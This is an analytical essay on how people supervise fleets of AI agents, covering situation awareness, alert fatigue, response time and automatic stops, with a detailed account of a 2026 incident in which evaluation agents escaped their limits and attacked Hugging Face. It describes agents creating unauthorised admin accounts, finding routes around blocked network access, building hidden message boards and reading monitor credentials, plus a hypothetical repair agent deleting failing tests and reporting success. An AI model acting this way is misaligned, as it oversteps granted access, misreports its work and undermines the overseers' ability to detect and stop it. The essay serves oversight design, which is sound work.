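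People who watch automation may stop paying attention, trust it too much, get less feedback or lose the skill to do the job themselves. Endsley and Kiris thought people in their experiment lost awareness most likely because their thinking changed from active to passive. For example, someone who moves billing records herself has to decide which months to include, so she notices that this month's bills are still changing. If she watches agent 371 move them instead, she can see the same dates on the screen without needing to think about them.

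*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 paper by Endsley and Kaber, divides the work that automation can take over into monitoring displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. A navigation program that only suggests routes leaves a person to choose one and follow it. An agent repairing a fault usually does all four tasks, which puts a fleet of agents near the top of the scale of automation.

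*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combines data from 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people had less situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed. A company that judges its fleet by routine shifts will therefore see mostly the benefits. The operator's weaker grasp of what the agents are doing may have no visible effect until the agents fail.

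Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to criticism from Kaber, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work. They argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and that their behavior cannot be predicted from their parts. This objection applies strongly to a fleet of agents that influence one another. It casts more doubt on estimates of how much awareness operators lose than on whether they lose any.

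Cummings and Mitchell note that situation awareness can fall when people are bored as well as when they are overloaded. An operator who has had nothing to do for three hours may need more time to understand a problem than one who has been moderately busy. Giving her more agents could keep her alert, but she would also have more to handle when several fail at once.

Findings on driving are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some earlier studies found that partly automated driving gave drivers an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

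How a display presents information also matters. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had eighteen people monitor one simulated vehicle at a time, either a self-driving car or a drone. In each of eighteen trials, up to three other vehicles converged on it, and participants reported where the danger came from. They used screens, a vest that vibrated on the side of the danger, or both. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher for the drone, which could face danger from 14 positions at three heights, compared with 8 positions for the car. The vest raised awareness ratings without raising workload ratings, with or without screens.

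These are self-ratings from SART. Demand normally lowers the SART score, so the drone would have scored lower even if people had understood it equally well, but they also rated their understanding lower. A vibrating vest does little to help locate a fault among 400 agents that have no physical position, but an operator could learn from a sound or vibration which group of agents needs attention while she reads something else.

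None of these experiments shows how long a person can monitor a fleet before their attention fails. The robot and drone sessions lasted 25 or 30 minutes, and in the 2026 experiment each vehicle travelled for only about ten seconds before the danger began. Someone who can supervise eight agents for half an hour may not be able to do so for a whole evening.

### Alert fatigue

Alerts are supposed to spare the operator from watching 400 green marks all evening. How well this works depends partly on how many alerts are real, because people respond less to alerts that are often false.

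*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects figures from several fields. According to a 2023 report by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or about one every 19 seconds. They could not deal with 67 percent of the alerts and said that 83 percent were false. In hospitals, between 85 and 99.4 percent of alarms are invalid, and an intensive-care nurse may face up to 350 alarms per bed per day.

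Conklin and colleagues also draw on interviews with security analysts that Alahmadi and colleagues published in 2022. Analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alerts that normally have a harmless local explanation. For example, if a backup program sets off the same alarm at two every night, an analyst doesn't gain much by investigating it again. Conklin and colleagues call ignoring such alerts rational, which is usually true for any single alert.

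Ignoring a class of alerts is risky when a few of them are real. Suppose an operator has opened 300 alerts about one agent reading another's files, and all of them were harmless. Even if one such alert in a hundred were real, she would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing 300 harmless ones in a row. At twenty such alerts a day, a real one would arrive about every five days. Her experience also comes from ordinary evenings, so she could infer little from it about a night when fourteen repair agents suddenly start exchanging reports.

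An operator who ignores certain alerts leaves no record of which ones she has stopped reading. It would be better for the company to turn off a useless alert, or replace it with a count that raises an alert only when the count rises sharply. Her colleagues could then see what she no longer checks, and someone could review that decision when the agents or their tasks change.

### Routing work by the operator's load

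Many alert systems decide what to show by estimating each event's risk. Conklin and colleagues propose also considering how much the operator can handle at the time. Their example is a submarine technician who operates the combat control systems and, under their proposal, would also monitor the security of a network of nearly a thousand devices. The crew can't resolve some of the network's alerts at sea, and others never clear.

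The proposed system estimates the technician's load from data that the submarine already records, so nobody has to wear sensors. For example, load would count as high with more than fifteen ships or other contacts nearby, or after three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, and as low during a training exercise. The system separately estimates the submarine's exposure to attack, which rises when the submarine has an active connection to the outside world.

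For each machine-written explanation of a possible problem, the system then chooses among four responses:

1. It handles and logs the case without asking anyone.
2. It asks the technician to check the single riskiest step in the explanation.
3. It asks for a full review of the explanation.
4. If the submarine can communicate, it passes the case to specialists on shore.

The system shows fewer minor cases when the technician is busy and raises alerts more readily when exposure is high. Keeping load and exposure separate matters because dangerous moments are often busy ones, and a system that reacted only to load would show fewer alerts just when an attack could do the most harm.

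A company could adapt this to a fleet of agents. An operator might be able to review twelve cases an hour on a quiet evening, but only four while she is also dealing with a failed server. The system would then show her the four most serious cases and keep the others for a colleague or a quieter hour. If the agents had to use an unfamiliar backup server in the meantime, exposure would rise, and the system might call a second person because the first could not review the additional cases.

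Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their main claim is a hypothesis. They have not shown that the submarine's data predict when people review alerts badly, and their thresholds still need calibrating. Such data may also be less informative in an office. A submarine records much of what keeps its crew busy, but an office system may not detect that an operator is on the telephone, tired, or absorbed in an agent that looks normal on her screen. The physiological sensors that Smith and colleagues tested would not fill this gap, because they could not predict comprehension.

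Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that routing by load could also make people too trusting. If the system handles more cases whenever the operator is busy, she may start approving whatever it shows her. They therefore require the system to save every case it handles alone and periodically send some of them to people for compulsory review. They also avoid signals that an attacker could influence, such as how often the display changes. The same precaution makes sense for agents, because an agent that could make the operator look busy could reduce how many of its actions she reviews.

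### When failure leaves no visible sign

It is usually obvious when a robot needs help. If it has stopped at a rock, anyone watching its speed can tell that its neglect time has run out. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can look effective while heading quickly into a dead end. Language-model agents can look effective for much longer while going wrong. A repair agent may delete the test that its code fails, report success and start on the next fault, while its row on the screen stays green.

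An operator can measure how long agents run before they stop or ask for help, but not how long they run before their work goes wrong. If repair agents typically ask for help after an hour and need 4 minutes of attention, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 16. But if some of them start making bad repairs after 15 minutes without any visible sign, their neglect time is shorter than an hour, and the fan-out of 16 is misleading.

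Olsen and Goodrich found that estimates of neglect time based on when people choose to intervene depend on trust, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner. If an operator gradually becomes complacent and checks her agents less often, their measured neglect time will rise even though they are no more reliable.

She can still decide how often to check. Suppose one silent failure occurs in every 100 hours of agent work, so a fleet of 400 has four an hour. If checking an agent takes her one minute and she does nothing else, she needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to check all of them. An agent that fails silently will run for half that time, on average, before she reaches it:

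4 failures an hour × 3⅓ hours ≈ 13 agents failing unnoticed at any moment

That assumes a one-minute check always finds the fault. If it finds only half of the faults, a failing agent runs for 10 hours on average before she catches it. If the fleet ran day and night and someone was always checking, about 40 of the 400 agents would be failing unnoticed at any given time. The number of agents a person can supervise therefore depends on how much undetected failure the company will accept, a factor the fan-out formula leaves out.

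Interaction time differs between robots and agents as well. A robot's camera and position on a map reveal most of what an operator needs to help it. To judge an agent, she may have to read what it has done since she last looked, and the longer she has left it alone, the more there is to read. Suppose she needs 2 minutes to start, plus 3 minutes for each hour of the agent's work:

| Agent works alone for | Operator needs | Fan-out |
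|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 13 |
| 10 hours | 32 minutes | 19 |

Fan-out in this example never exceeds 21, however long the agents can work alone, because she spends a twentieth as long reading each agent's work as the agent spends doing it. To supervise 400 agents, she would have to read far less, either by relying on summaries or by checking only some of the work.

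Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with a memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. A neglect time that a company measured in March may be wrong by April. Agents can also start sub-agents, so the number of agents one person supervises may change during a shift. Richard and colleagues argue that people can judge how far to rely on a system only if they know how well it normally performs, and that having an operator present does not guarantee oversight.

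Some differences help the operator. When thirty repair agents fail because the same password has expired, they all join the queue at once, and the formula would count thirty interactions. But an operator who recognises the common cause can help all thirty by replacing the password once. Software agents are also easy to copy and replay, so a company can run the same task many times and have experts check the work in full after 10 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours. This would show roughly when silent faults begin on that task, which would be a better guide to how long to leave the agents alone than when they first ask for help.

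## When agents act faster than people can respond

How long an operator can safely leave agents alone also depends on how much the agents can do before she stops them. Response time runs from an agent's first harmful act to the moment the agent stops. It includes the time needed to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and intervene.

Suppose agent 371 starts overwriting this month's bills at 8:40, at a rate of one a second. Detection takes until 8:43, when a monitor raises an alert. Understanding takes until 8:48, because the operator has to look up which months the manager approved. She telephones the manager, and at 8:51 they decide to stop the agent. Intervention, which here means withdrawing its access to the database, takes another minute. The response time is 12 minutes, and a simple relation gives the damage:

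Actions before the stop = rate of action × response time

60 bills a minute × 12 minutes = 720 bills

Each minute saved in any of the four parts spares 60 bills, so it makes sense to start with the part that takes longest. The company can also slow the agent down. If the alert at 8:43 had automatically slowed it to one bill a minute, the agent would have overwritten only 189 bills by 8:52, even if people had responded no faster.

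The relation assumes a steady rate, but the rate rises when a behaviour spreads through a fleet. Suppose a group of agents takes 100 harmful actions in the first hour, and the number doubles every hour. The agents take 1,500 harmful actions if people need four hours to respond, but only 300 if they need two. Halving the response time then prevents 80 percent of the harmful actions, compared with half at a steady rate.

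### The pace of the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the July intrusion, using logs from an outside server that the agents had taken over. The first came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The daily counts in the table come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account by the IT company noze of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). They add up to 17,613, which matches the total in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The last column assumes one minute to review each action.

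| Day | Recovered actions | Average per hour | Hours to review them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 176 | 63 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | 19 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | 128 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | 65 |
| 13 July (to 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 | 19 |

One reviewer working around the clock could have kept up on 10 July but would have fallen more than 6,200 actions behind on 11 July. Keeping up with the average rate on 11 July would have taken six people working at once, so a company that based its staffing on 10 July would have had a sixth of the people it needed the next day.

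The true rate was probably higher at times, because the table covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and a daily average hides bursts. A minute per action is also optimistic, since the agents encrypted much of what they sent. Even after Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, reviewing them at a minute each would still take 105 hours, nearly as long as the campaign lasted. Reading the agents' messages to one another would have been no quicker. Redwood Research counts more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or about 550 an hour.

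However, people can stop an intrusion without reviewing every action. Recognising one hostile action is enough, and Hugging Face's security tools did detect signs of the attack while it was happening. According to noze, nobody combined these signs because the alerts did not get the priority they deserved. According to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the tools did connect the signs but did not alert the staff on call. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) fits the second account better, since it says that correlating signals revealed the compromise. In both accounts, Hugging Face lost time between the tools detecting signs of the attack and a person looking at them.

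The busiest day was a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on the Monday. The company says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone "in minutes, any day of the week".

OpenAI took longer to respond, about nine days, and detection took about eight of them. Its agents first read files from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, after an alert about different activity inside its own infrastructure. The next day it found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the evaluations. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion a week earlier. Reuters had already reported the delay from unnamed sources, in an article The Straits Times published as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies", but the dates in the company's own technical report confirm the delay.

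A response is over only when nothing the agents left behind still works, so responders had to do more than end the agents' programs. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and shut down six workloads that they had started. The day before, agents running a different model had used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access.

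### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

OpenAI has since set itself two targets. It aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces worrying activity. If the staff it pages cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. At the average rate of 11 July, the agents would take about 320 actions in that time:

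320 actions an hour × (½ hour + ½ hour) = 320 actions

The total would probably be higher, because timing starts when the monitor flags the activity, not at the first harmful act. If the monitor takes two hours to flag it, another 640 actions occur. Carrying out the pause also takes time.

Whether 320 actions are too many depends on what they are. On the evening of 11 July, according to noze, the agents took full control of one of Hugging Face's machines at 19:53 UTC, joined the company's private network at 21:23 and gained administrator access to several groups of machines at 22:43. If a monitor had flagged the activity at 19:53 and the staff had taken the full hour to pause the agents, they would still have prevented the two later steps. If the monitor had taken two hours to flag it and the staff another hour to respond, the pause would have come at 22:53, ten minutes after the agents gained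 administrator access.

Other fleets can take far more actions in the same hour. If the fourteen repair agents that exchange reports each act every ten seconds, they take 5,040.

The new default may matter more than the length of the targets. Under the new rule, the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false, but the alert was correct. If an operator is unsure what she is looking at, she now has a reason to pause the agents rather than wait.

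The targets still depend on people to notice the page and act on it. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if staff do not respond within a short time. The targets also matter only if detection comes early. If OpenAI is right that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, responding within an hour would have been quick enough. But detection in July was so slow that responding within a minute instead would have made almost no difference.

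### Knight Capital and the flash crash

Electronic markets had this problem earlier, with trading programs that act in fractions of a second. In late July 2012, the US broker Knight Capital made a mistake while installing new code in the program that sent its orders to the market. On 1 August the new code set off a defective function, and the program stopped registering when orders had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013). Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, and it settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings.

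Knight's program sent about 1,480 orders a second. It took as many actions in about a fifth of a second as the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion took in an hour on their busiest day. If a person had noticed the fault after ten seconds and needed only another minute to understand it and stop the program, it would already have sent more than 100,000 orders.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the program and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not review them before the opening, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the case. The system had therefore detected the error before the first bad order, but the response failed because nobody read and understood the warning.

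Quimbee also says that Knight kept sending orders while its technical staff looked for the cause. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. An operator whose agents are doing expensive damage would do better to stop them before looking for the cause, provided that stopping is safe.

The SEC found that controls were missing, including one to compare the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. Such a check would not have required anyone to identify the fault. Brokers often split one customer's order into many smaller ones, so the limit on outgoing orders would have had to be high, but even a limit of 10,000 would have stopped the program in about seven seconds.

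An automatic stop worked during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The price of a heavily traded futures contract based on the S&P 500 share index fell by about 5 percent in less than five minutes. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, selling pressure eased during the pause, and the price steadied and began to recover soon after trading resumed.

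No person could have worked out what was happening in five seconds. If the pause helped, it did so by giving traders and their programs time to place new orders, but the timing of the recovery does not prove that the pause caused it. The pause applied to only one contract. Many firms' trading programs also had automatic stops, and when these programs withdrew from the market, some shares had few buyers left, and a few shares briefly sold for a cent. A stop that is sensible for one program can therefore cause trouble when many programs stop at once. The same could happen in a fleet of agents that depend on one another's work.

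### Approving, interrupting and setting limits

A person can approve each action before the agent carries it out, watch the agent and interrupt it, or set limits in advance for a machine to enforce. The table applies these arrangements to agent 371.

| Arrangement | How it works for agent 371 | Bills wrongly overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The operator confirms every bill before the agent changes it | None, if she notices the wrong month |
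| Interruption | The operator stops the agent after 12 minutes | 720 |
| Enforced limit | The database refuses further changes after 50 bills until someone checks them | 50 |

Approval slows the agent to the speed of the person approving its work. At one minute per bill, the operator approves 60 an hour, while the agent could change 3,600. Approving everything the evening shift's fleet does would take 2,400 people, and someone who has just approved 500 correct bills may not read the next one closely. Approval therefore suits actions that are rare and could do great harm. It also slows the people who respond to an attack, according to a commentary in CyberScoop. If the security team needs a manager's approval to cancel each credential, the agents can keep using those credentials until the manager answers.

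Interruption lets the agent work at full speed without the operator having to read everything. But it depends on her situation awareness more than the other two arrangements do, because she has to notice that something is wrong and understand it while the agent keeps working. It works well if the company can tolerate whatever the agent does during a realistic response time, including while the operator is looking at something else.

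An enforced limit takes effect in a fraction of a second, even when nobody is watching, but people have to decide in advance what it should cover. Dubach reports that in the July intrusion, Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, yet the agents got into one file-like object that held 136 keys. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls also refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found another route.

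A blocked action should also raise an alert, because the agent may keep trying. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that language-model agents let an attacker replace failed paths faster. The company running the agents also has to prevent them from changing their own limits. OpenAI, for example, is adding controls to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

Limits and interruption work well together because a limit gives a person time to think. If the database limits agent 371 to 50 bills, the operator can take 12 minutes or even an hour to respond, which delays the work but allows no further damage.

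### Hard cases for automatic stops

The response-time relation counts all actions alike, although some are much easier to undo than others. An engineer can restore the previous version of code that a repair agent has broken, but nobody can take back one customer's records once an agent has emailed them to another. Hugging Face could replace the credentials that the agents had taken in July, but it could not undo their access to five customers' datasets.

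A company can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. If replies to customers wait in an outbox for 15 minutes and the response time is 12, the operator can cancel every bad reply, and few customers will notice the delay. The hold wouldn't help if detection took a day.

A single act can also cause harm that grows until somebody corrects it. In March 2026, an incident involving an AI agent at Meta left data exposed for two hours. If one wrong permission exposes a database, the relation counts one action, however long the database stays open. The number of people who open it in that time is a better measure of the harm. Limiting how many actions an agent may take would not help here. A permission that expired after 15 minutes unless someone renewed it would cut a two-hour exposure to 15 minutes, though anyone who had already copied the data would still have it.

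Stopping agents automatically can also halt a lot of useful work. The monitor in the earlier example raised about 1,000 false alerts a day. If each one stopped a run for 30 minutes, they would cost about 500 hours of agents' work every day. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a false stop costs and how much harm a correct one prevents. Suppose a false stop costs $200 and a correct one prevents $10,000 of damage. Stopping then pays only if the chance that the alert is real is above about 2 percent:

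200 ÷ (200 + 10,000) ≈ 2%

Fewer than 1 percent of the monitor's alerts were real, so stopping a run at every alert would cost more than it saved. After a stronger model had checked the alerts, about 14 percent of those that remained were real, and stopping at every remaining alert would be worth the cost. If a correct stop prevented $1 million of damage, it would be worth stopping even at every unchecked alert.

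The delay a pause causes also depends on how many agents it stops. Pausing only agent 212 delays one repair, while pausing the whole fleet also delays the work of the 399 other agents. OpenAI is developing tools that let responders halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or task. A narrow stop delays less work but may miss other agents that are doing the same thing, so the operator needs to know how far the problem has spread before she chooses which agents to stop.

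Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. If agent 371 halts halfway through a customer's records, some bills are in the old database and some in the new one, and the customer may receive two demands for payment or none. The software needs a safe place to stop, such as the end of each customer's records. Waiting to reach it might add a few seconds to agent 371's response time, which is probably worth it.

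People who keep losing work to false stops will want higher thresholds, but higher thresholds let through more harm that builds slowly. Going by the daily averages, an alarm set at 200 actions an hour would have stayed silent on 9 and 10 July and gone off only on 11 July, the day the agents got into Hugging Face. SANS, which trains security staff, similarly notes that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation.

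Limits on totals can catch some of this. If an alarm goes off when an agent reads more than 100 customer records in an hour, an agent that reads 90 an hour never sets it off but reads 2,160 in a day. A second limit of 500 records a day would stop that agent in under six hours. Fourteen agents could still read 7,000 records a day between them without any one exceeding its limit, so the group needs a limit as well. Knight Capital lacked an effective limit of this kind. The SEC found that its controls could not block orders that took the firm as a whole past its capital thresholds.

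Keeping such totals requires identifiers that persist from one sandbox to the next. The attack on Hugging Face came from what the company calls a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and a counter that restarts with every new sandbox would never reach its limit.

Even a good total misses an agent that can do its harm in one or two acts. To catch such agents, SANS recommends traps, such as fake credentials and fake systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, and OpenAI is adding similar tripwires. An agent that uses a fake credential has probably gone beyond its task, so false alarms should be rare enough to justify stopping it immediately. SANS says agents cannot easily tell these traps from real systems, though that may change as models improve. Traps also don't catch agents that never encounter them.

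## Awareness shared among people, tools and organisations

An alert or a trap helps only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. On the evening shift, one operator has followed the whole fleet, but in most companies the information would be split among several people and tools. Suppose the operator knows that agent 371 will start on this month's bills at 8:40. The billing manager, who has gone home, knows that customers are still disputing those bills. The database contains a log of every correction since noon, which neither of them has opened. Together, the two people and the log have all the facts needed to stop the agent, but it carries on because nobody has combined them.

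### Team, shared and distributed awareness

Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every team member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. The operator decides whether agent 371 may continue, so by this definition the team's awareness is poor as long as she doesn't know about the disputes, even if the manager does.

Shared situation awareness is the degree to which team members have the same awareness of what they all need to know. The operator and the manager both need to know which months agent 371 will move, but only the manager needs to know what each customer wrote. When shared awareness fails, people act on conflicting beliefs. The manager might promise a customer a corrected bill by morning while the operator lets the agent move the old one. People can also agree and still be wrong, since both the operator and the manager could mistakenly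 believe that the job covers only last year's bills.

Distributed situation awareness is the view that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and tools, with no single person or tool holding all of it. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton and colleagues, 2006) argues that people with different purposes will understand a situation differently, and that a shared understanding isn't always desirable. Their views need to be compatible, and information has to reach the right place when somebody needs it. The theory predicts failures in the exchanges between people and tools, so an accident can happen even when everyone does their own job well with the information they have. It also implies that copying every alert to everyone would help little.

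It is useful to ask which tool held the data and who should have received it, even if critics are right that a log can hold data but cannot be aware of anything.

The three ideas suggest different remedies for agent 371. To improve team awareness, the company would brief the operator on the disputes. To improve shared awareness, it would have her and the manager work from the same written plan. To improve distributed awareness, it might have the database require the manager's confirmation before any agent changes a disputed bill, which would work even if the operator never learned why. The distributed theory is harder to test than the other two, because almost any accident can be blamed afterwards on information that wasn't passed on.

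### The first sighting and the first alert

OpenAI recognised on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The table shows the number of days from each earlier date to that recognition, and the main failure at OpenAI.

| Date | What people knew or did | Days to recognition | Main failure at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | 55 | Communication |
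| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to an evaluation and advised that it need not stop | 23 | Projection |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared server | 15 | Communication |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI noticing | 9 | Perception |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 4 | Comprehension |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation | 1 | None, though stopping took hours |

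Most of this history comes from OpenAI itself. The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research covers only events from 26 June to 13 July, so it is little help with the first and last rows.

Agents left their first message on the shared server on 12 May, during a training run. On 26 May, agents first used the server to reach the internet, which their tasks did not allow. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw both kinds of activity "around the same time", so the figure of 55 days is approximate. The team did well at perception, seeing the messages about two weeks after they began and the internet access almost at once.

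OpenAI does not say how the team interpreted this or whom it told. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the company knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because a team can see that agents are online without knowing how they got there. By 5 July, the observation had not reached the leaders who needed it, so communication failed, and comprehension may have failed too.

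The delay mattered because OpenAI was still training models. On 11 June, 16 days after the sighting, it began training a "highly persistent" experimental model that had access to the server and the messages on it. The date comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. That model appears to have carried out most of the attack. If somebody had closed the channel in those 16 days, the model might never have learned to use it, although OpenAI has since found that agents improvised other channels during training.

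The staff who answered the alert of 27 June traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation, found the message board, and saw that agents were using the server to move through the network. They seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the server the evening before, since OpenAI first reports finding this on 5 July.

The staff's advice to let the evaluation continue suggests a failure of projection. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but agents might be expected to scan a network in a hacking test, and the staff may have assumed that the activity would stay inside it. Or they may have foreseen some risk and judged the test worth it, which would make this a bad decision rather than a lapse of awareness. The agents kept control of the server for another eight days.

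### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the server and it stopped working. The next day, responders found a user account, storage areas and programs that agents had created without permission. They took the server offline, saved its storage for analysis and cancelled the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the server, closed the route the agents had used to gain control and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

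The response to the break-in was quick and thorough, but the leaders in charge of it still didn't know about the message board, so they treated the flaw as the problem. OpenAI says the rebuild cleared the board as a "side effect". Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again six minutes after midnight UTC and had a new message board that afternoon.

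By the time of the restart, the team in May, the on-call staff in June and the responders in July had between them seen almost everything they needed to predict this. OpenAI does not say whether anyone was involved more than once. Someone who knew what all three groups knew could have seen that the agents tended to look for ways to communicate, and that closing one route would not stop them.

Endsley's definition of team awareness explains this failure well. The leaders had to decide whether the evaluations could safely resume, but they lacked information they needed. A briefing from the on-call staff would have supplied much of it. The distributed view adds a remedy that doesn't rely on anyone remembering to give one. The company could require a search for every earlier alert and staff report about an evaluation before restarting it. This search would have found the 27 June alert about the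 same evaluation. It might have missed the May sighting, which seems to have concerned a training run, unless it also covered everything that used the same server.

### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI has no record of anyone noticing, between 8 July and 19 July, what the agents were doing. This failure of perception had an organisational cause. OpenAI already used monitors that read models' written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not use them on these evaluations. Staff watching the monitors could therefore have missed the agents' activity even if they were fully alert.

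Hugging Face had monitoring tools on the systems that the agents attacked. According to the company's disclosure, a language model separates real signs of trouble from daily noise in its security records, and connecting several such signs revealed the intrusion. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that the agents' successful path was hidden among thousands of failed attempts, and that defenders had to connect weak signs from several systems while the agents kept trying new ones.

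The better-supported explanation for the delay is that the resulting alert did not rank high enough to page anyone. In Endsley's terms, the tools handled perception of the attack and part of comprehension, but communication with people then failed. The agents read their first files from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered came about 57 hours later, on Monday, after its security team had cut off the agents' access.

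A priority rating determines who hears about an alert and how soon, so a rating that is too low can waste good analysis. The arithmetic of weak signs makes this an easy mistake. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10,000, and that each of five signs is five times as likely during an attack as at other times. One sign raises the chance to about 1 in 2,000, which hardly justifies waking anyone. All five together raise it to nearly 1 in 4, provided they are independent:

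1/10,000 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 0.31, or odds of about 1 to 3

A tool that rates a group of alerts by its most serious member would still put this case near the bottom of the list, while one that raises the rating as alerts appear on more systems would page someone. The alerts are rarely fully independent, because one faulty update can trigger them on five systems at once. The true chance would therefore usually be lower than 1 in 4, but still far too high to leave the case until Monday.

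Hugging Face's failure was narrower than OpenAI's. Its tools had the information and needed to pass it to a person on call. At OpenAI, people had already seen the warning signs, but the information had to pass from one group to another, and there was no agreed rule about which groups needed it. A company can fix the first problem largely by changing its alert settings, as Hugging Face has done, but fixing the second requires people to recognise that something they have seen matters to somebody else's work.

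### How the two companies made the connection

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. It described an autonomous system that ran in many short-lived test environments and seemed to be built on software for security research. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison's timeline puts this contact on 16 July.)

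The description resembled OpenAI's own evaluation, which had broken out of its limits twice in two months. Comprehension failed because nobody seems to have made the comparison. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI thought it had repaired the server, and many other organisations could have run such agents. The staff who read the disclosure were also asking whether OpenAI was a victim, and would have needed to know about the earlier events to ask whether it was the source. Still, searching the evaluation's network records for traffic connected with Hugging Face would have been an easy precaution and might have saved three days.

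On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of accounts connected with the shared server. Nothing in the alert indicated a connection to Hugging Face. Responders linked it to the hacking evaluation and began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the sensors. If the agents had been able to switch the sensors off, responders could have been unable to monitor the attack while trying to understand it.

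On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account in its investigation, so the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

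This is the part of the history that the theory of distributed awareness fits best. No team spanned the two companies, so nobody's job required the whole picture. OpenAI had the credentials but did not know that an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face knew about the theft and had evidence that led back to OpenAI, although neither company has said when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name or whether it could have identified OpenAI from it. The companies found the answer by comparing what they had, after OpenAI called about something else. If OpenAI had cancelled the credentials through an automatic form, they might have taken longer to make the connection.

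The agents shared information much faster than the two companies did. Credentials from Hugging Face's production systems were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first files came back, whereas the companies took nine days to compare what they knew. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies, because the agents could post nearly everything in one place, while people in a security investigation have to consider who may see the evidence and whether sharing it could expose customers.

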